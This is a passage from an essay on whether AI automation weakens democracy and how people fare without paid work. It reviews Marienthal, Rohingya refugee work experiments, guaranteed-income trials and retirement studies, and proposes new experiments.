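| Police and army | Machines replace most of the people who could refuse an order | Laws keep people in these jobs, and courts enforce the laws |
| Mistakes by automated systems | Correction takes longer than the four years of Robodebt | Courts stop unlawful systems within months |

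Testing whether automation weakens democracy requires a comparison with less automated democracies, because democracy has weakened in many countries for reasons unrelated to AI. A decade of stable democracy would also prove little if most people still had jobs in 2036, because their work would still be needed.

Particular groups of workers could provide evidence sooner. Dockworkers have had unusual political influence because they can close a port. If their unions keep winning favourable laws after ports automate their cranes, organisation and votes can preserve more influence than Drago and Laine expect. If the unions lose their influence along with their power to close a port, while similar unions at ports with human crane drivers keep theirs, that would suggest other workers could also lose political influence when machines replace them.

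## How people fare without paid work

People who kept their votes and a secure income might still do badly without jobs. Social scientists have studied people without paid work for almost a century, starting in a small Austrian town.

### The town that lost its factory

The only factory in Marienthal, 25 km south of Vienna, closed in 1930. Marcus, in *Austria*, writes that the factory's 1,200 workers lost their jobs and almost three-quarters of the population came to depend on government support. Otto Bauer, who led Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the town to settle an argument about whether long unemployment makes people rebellious or apathetic. A team of young researchers arrived in late 1931. According to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020), they compiled records on 478 families, time sheets for 80 people and meal records for 40 families.

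*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) found that people in the town who lost their paid work became apathetic. They had far more free time and did less with it. *Why Work Matters* (Sullivan, 2007) quotes an essay on the study which reports that the town's clubs declined, men stopped wearing watches, and library loans fell by half in two years. The library had stopped charging for loans, so poverty doesn't easily explain the drop. Interest in politics fell too, whereas American pensioners, who also had free time but could count on their income, became more active.

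Marie Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. She argued that besides a wage, a job gives people a structure for their time, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, status, and a reason to be active. The experience of the women of Marienthal partly supports her theory, because they still had households to run and their days stayed more structured than the men's.

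But the town was also very poor. Among the families the team studied most closely, those it called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, and those it called "apathetic" had about 19. Some of the apparent effect of idleness may have come from hunger and worry.

### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of work from those of money by giving some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% screened positive for depression. The researchers randomly assigned whole camp blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks.

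| Group | People | Pay per week | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | A five-minute survey |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | The same survey |
| Work | 415 | 450 taka on average | The same survey and about three days' work |

The larger sum was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week. Workers walked through the block four times a day and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to plan services.

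Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control, into one index of well-being. Work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect, although it made people more satisfied with their lives. Depression was ten percentage points less common in the work group than in the comparison group. Depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Some of the gains remained six weeks after the job ended.

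After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked what pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then had these people choose between the unpaid work and a payment for answering a short survey. Even when the payment was 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, most of them (55% of all the workers) still chose to work. Nearly everyone who had said they wanted the extra week completed it.

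The experiment gives Jahoda's theory less support than the main result suggests. Some workers got a calendar of their working days in advance, but this extra structure made no difference to their well-being. The job led to only about half an extra conversation a day, mostly on days off. Neither test is decisive, since everyone in the work group had some routine. Doing the work did matter, because well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since a person last worked.

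The clearest change was in how people saw their place in the family. Men ranked themselves higher if they worked and lower if they got only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both groups. So the job may have helped men partly by relieving the shame of not providing, a shame that depends on living in a society where people expect men to earn.

### The same job without pay

A larger experiment in the camps added a group who did the job as volunteers. Lane and Kelley (2024), in *The favourable impact of livelihood opportunities for vulnerable Rohingya refugees*, report on 2,513 married couples. Either the husband or the wife got six weeks of paid work, cash equal to the wages, or the same work unpaid. A comparison group got none of these. Paid work helped both men and women. The volunteers spent less time idle, but their well-being did not improve.

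This is hard to reconcile with the many people who chose to work without pay. But they had already done the job for eight weeks as paid employees and were agreeing to only one more week, and people can be wrong about what will do them good. If the volunteers' result holds elsewhere, keeping people busy is not enough, and volunteering looks less likely to be able to replace jobs. But pay may have mattered because it let people provide for their families, or because it showed that somebody valued their work, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

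The effect of a job on a couple's well-being also depends on custom. *Household Preferences for Female Employment* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2025) found that when a husband had a six-week job, his wife's well-being rose about as much as his own. When a wife had the job, her well-being rose but her husband's did not change. The researchers think the likeliest reason is that both spouses saw earning as the man's role. Yet a wife's six weeks of work shifted her husband's view of who should work. Fifteen months later, about half of the husbands whose wives had worked wanted their wives to get a new one-week job, compared with a quarter of the men who had held the job themselves.

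### How little work may be enough

The camp job took about seven and a half hours a week, and British evidence also suggests that a small job can be enough to improve well-being. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a survey that followed more than 70,000 people for almost a decade to examine what happened when people without jobs started work. For most groups, well-being differed little between those working one to eight hours a week and those working 44 to 48. PsyBlog's *The Most Effective ‘Dose’ Of Work For Mental Health* reports that men's well-being rose by about 30% with eight hours of work a week, while women needed 20 hours for the same gain.

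If eight hours of paid work a week is enough to get the mental health benefit of a job, five people could share one 40-hour job and all get that benefit. That would make something like Keynes's fifteen-hour week a serious alternative to Danaher's life of games, though each person would earn only a fifth of the wage and would need another source of income.

Nobody assigned the British workers their hours at random. People often take a job when their health or family situation is already improving, and someone who works one day a week may be a student or parent who wants those hours. Job quality also matters. Senhu Wang, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that jobs where employers treat people disrespectfully or give them no security do not bring the same benefits.

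There is also some evidence from full-time workers who cut their hours. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of mostly European schemes, found that workers' mental health tended to improve when they went down to 30–35 hours a week on full pay. This doesn't mean they would have gained more by stopping work entirely.

### Money without a layoff

Lottery winners get money without losing a job, so their lives show the effect of wealth alone. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less or nothing, and the difference lasted more than a decade without fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller. Because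 most Swedish winners keep working and live among people who work, these results are weak evidence about life without a job.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest American trial of a guaranteed income, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%. In the latest results, from January 2026, they reduced the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and they did not find better jobs. They felt better in the first year, but the difference had mostly gone by the second.

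Most of them still had jobs, however. OpenResearch ran the study, and its *Key Findings* reports that 72% of recipients and 74% of the comparison group said they were employed at the end of the programme. The trial therefore can't show how the few who stopped working got on. If the four in every hundred who were out of work because of the money each became happier by a full standard deviation, the average for the whole hundred would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations. A trial of this size could easily miss that rise, or a similar fall if those four became miserable.

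How recipients used their time may also have depended on age. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that recipients in their 20s worked just under two hours less a week and spent most of that time on education. Vivalt and colleagues are more cautious because the gains in education could be due to chance. Miller's *New Research* mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, which one would not expect if money made people lose interest in it.

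Newer trials have not yet filled the gap, because none offered payments both large and permanent enough to let most people give up work for good. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a February 2026 working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots since 2017. In the 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German trial that paid people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. The recipients went on working about as much as the comparison group. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) cites the German results as evidence that well-being depends on a sense of autonomy, but adds that people need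 meaning, status and structure as well, which a payment may not supply.

### Is it the lost work or the shame?

Retirement helps separate the effects of shame from those of idleness, because nobody blames a 70-year-old for not having a job. In 2014, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days can't have changed much, since they had no job before or after, but they no longer counted as unemployed.

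*The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, found that retired people, students and homemakers, like the unemployed, reported less structure, social contact, shared purpose and activity than employees did. However, it found no clear difference in status between those first three groups and employees. If retired people are content with less routine, then much of the harm of unemployment may come from losing status, and less from losing routine. But retired people usually have a working life to look back on, and many are glad of the rest.

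In 2020, Austria's employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal, the old factory town. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned some participants to start later than others. Those who started first ended up with more money and better well-being. But people still waiting for their jobs also reported better well-being, higher status and a stronger sense of belonging than similar people elsewhere. The work itself can't have caused this, because they hadn't started yet.

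### What might change if nearly everyone stopped

All these people lived in societies where most adults work or expect to. Someone who loses a job there usually loses both income and standing, and their friends are busy all day. In a society where hardly anyone had a job, some of these losses would disappear.

People without jobs might be less lonely on weekdays if nobody had to work. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in 2014 that unemployed Americans feel better at weekends, by nearly as much as people with jobs do, largely because their friends and family are free then. The shame of being unemployed would probably fade too, though perhaps not for people who had grown up expecting to earn. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurts people less when more of those around them are also unemployed.

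Unemployment can still harm people when most of those around them are out of work too. Nearly everyone in Marienthal and in the refugee camps was jobless, and both groups did badly. Poverty and, for the refugees, the violence they had fled must explain much of this. But the camp job helped people even though almost all their neighbours were idle, which suggests that paid work would still have some benefit if joblessness were normal.

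The effect of money on life satisfaction seems likely to hold in a society where no one has a paid job, provided that people trust the money to keep coming. Swedish prize winners can trust that it will, but the American recipients could not. The finding about volunteers is the hardest to apply to such a society. Volunteering might become the usual way to earn respect, but it might also feel pointless if everyone knew that a machine could do the task better.

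To find out how people fare without paid work, researchers would need to pay whole communities enough to live on for many years. A trial in Kenya pays every adult in dozens of villages for twelve years, but only about $0.75 a day, and people there have kept working. Paying $30,000 a year to every adult in ten American towns with 2,000 adults each would cost $600 million a year, or $6 billion over a decade. Half of the towns could also get well-funded clubs, workshops and organised volunteering, to test whether these can replace what people get from jobs besides pay. The children would be the most informative participants because they might reach adulthood without ever expecting to work, although they would still see people in the next town going to work.

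Early retirement would allow a cheaper test. A government could offer people in their 50s full pay to stop working, and choose at random whether to offer this to a few people in each workplace or to everyone of that age. Some would retire alone and others with most of their friends, on the same income and without disgrace. If those who retired together did as well as similar people who kept working, but those who retired alone did worse, the harm of not working would come mostly from being out of work while one's friends still have jobs. If both groups became listless after a few years, Jahoda's theory would look much stronger.
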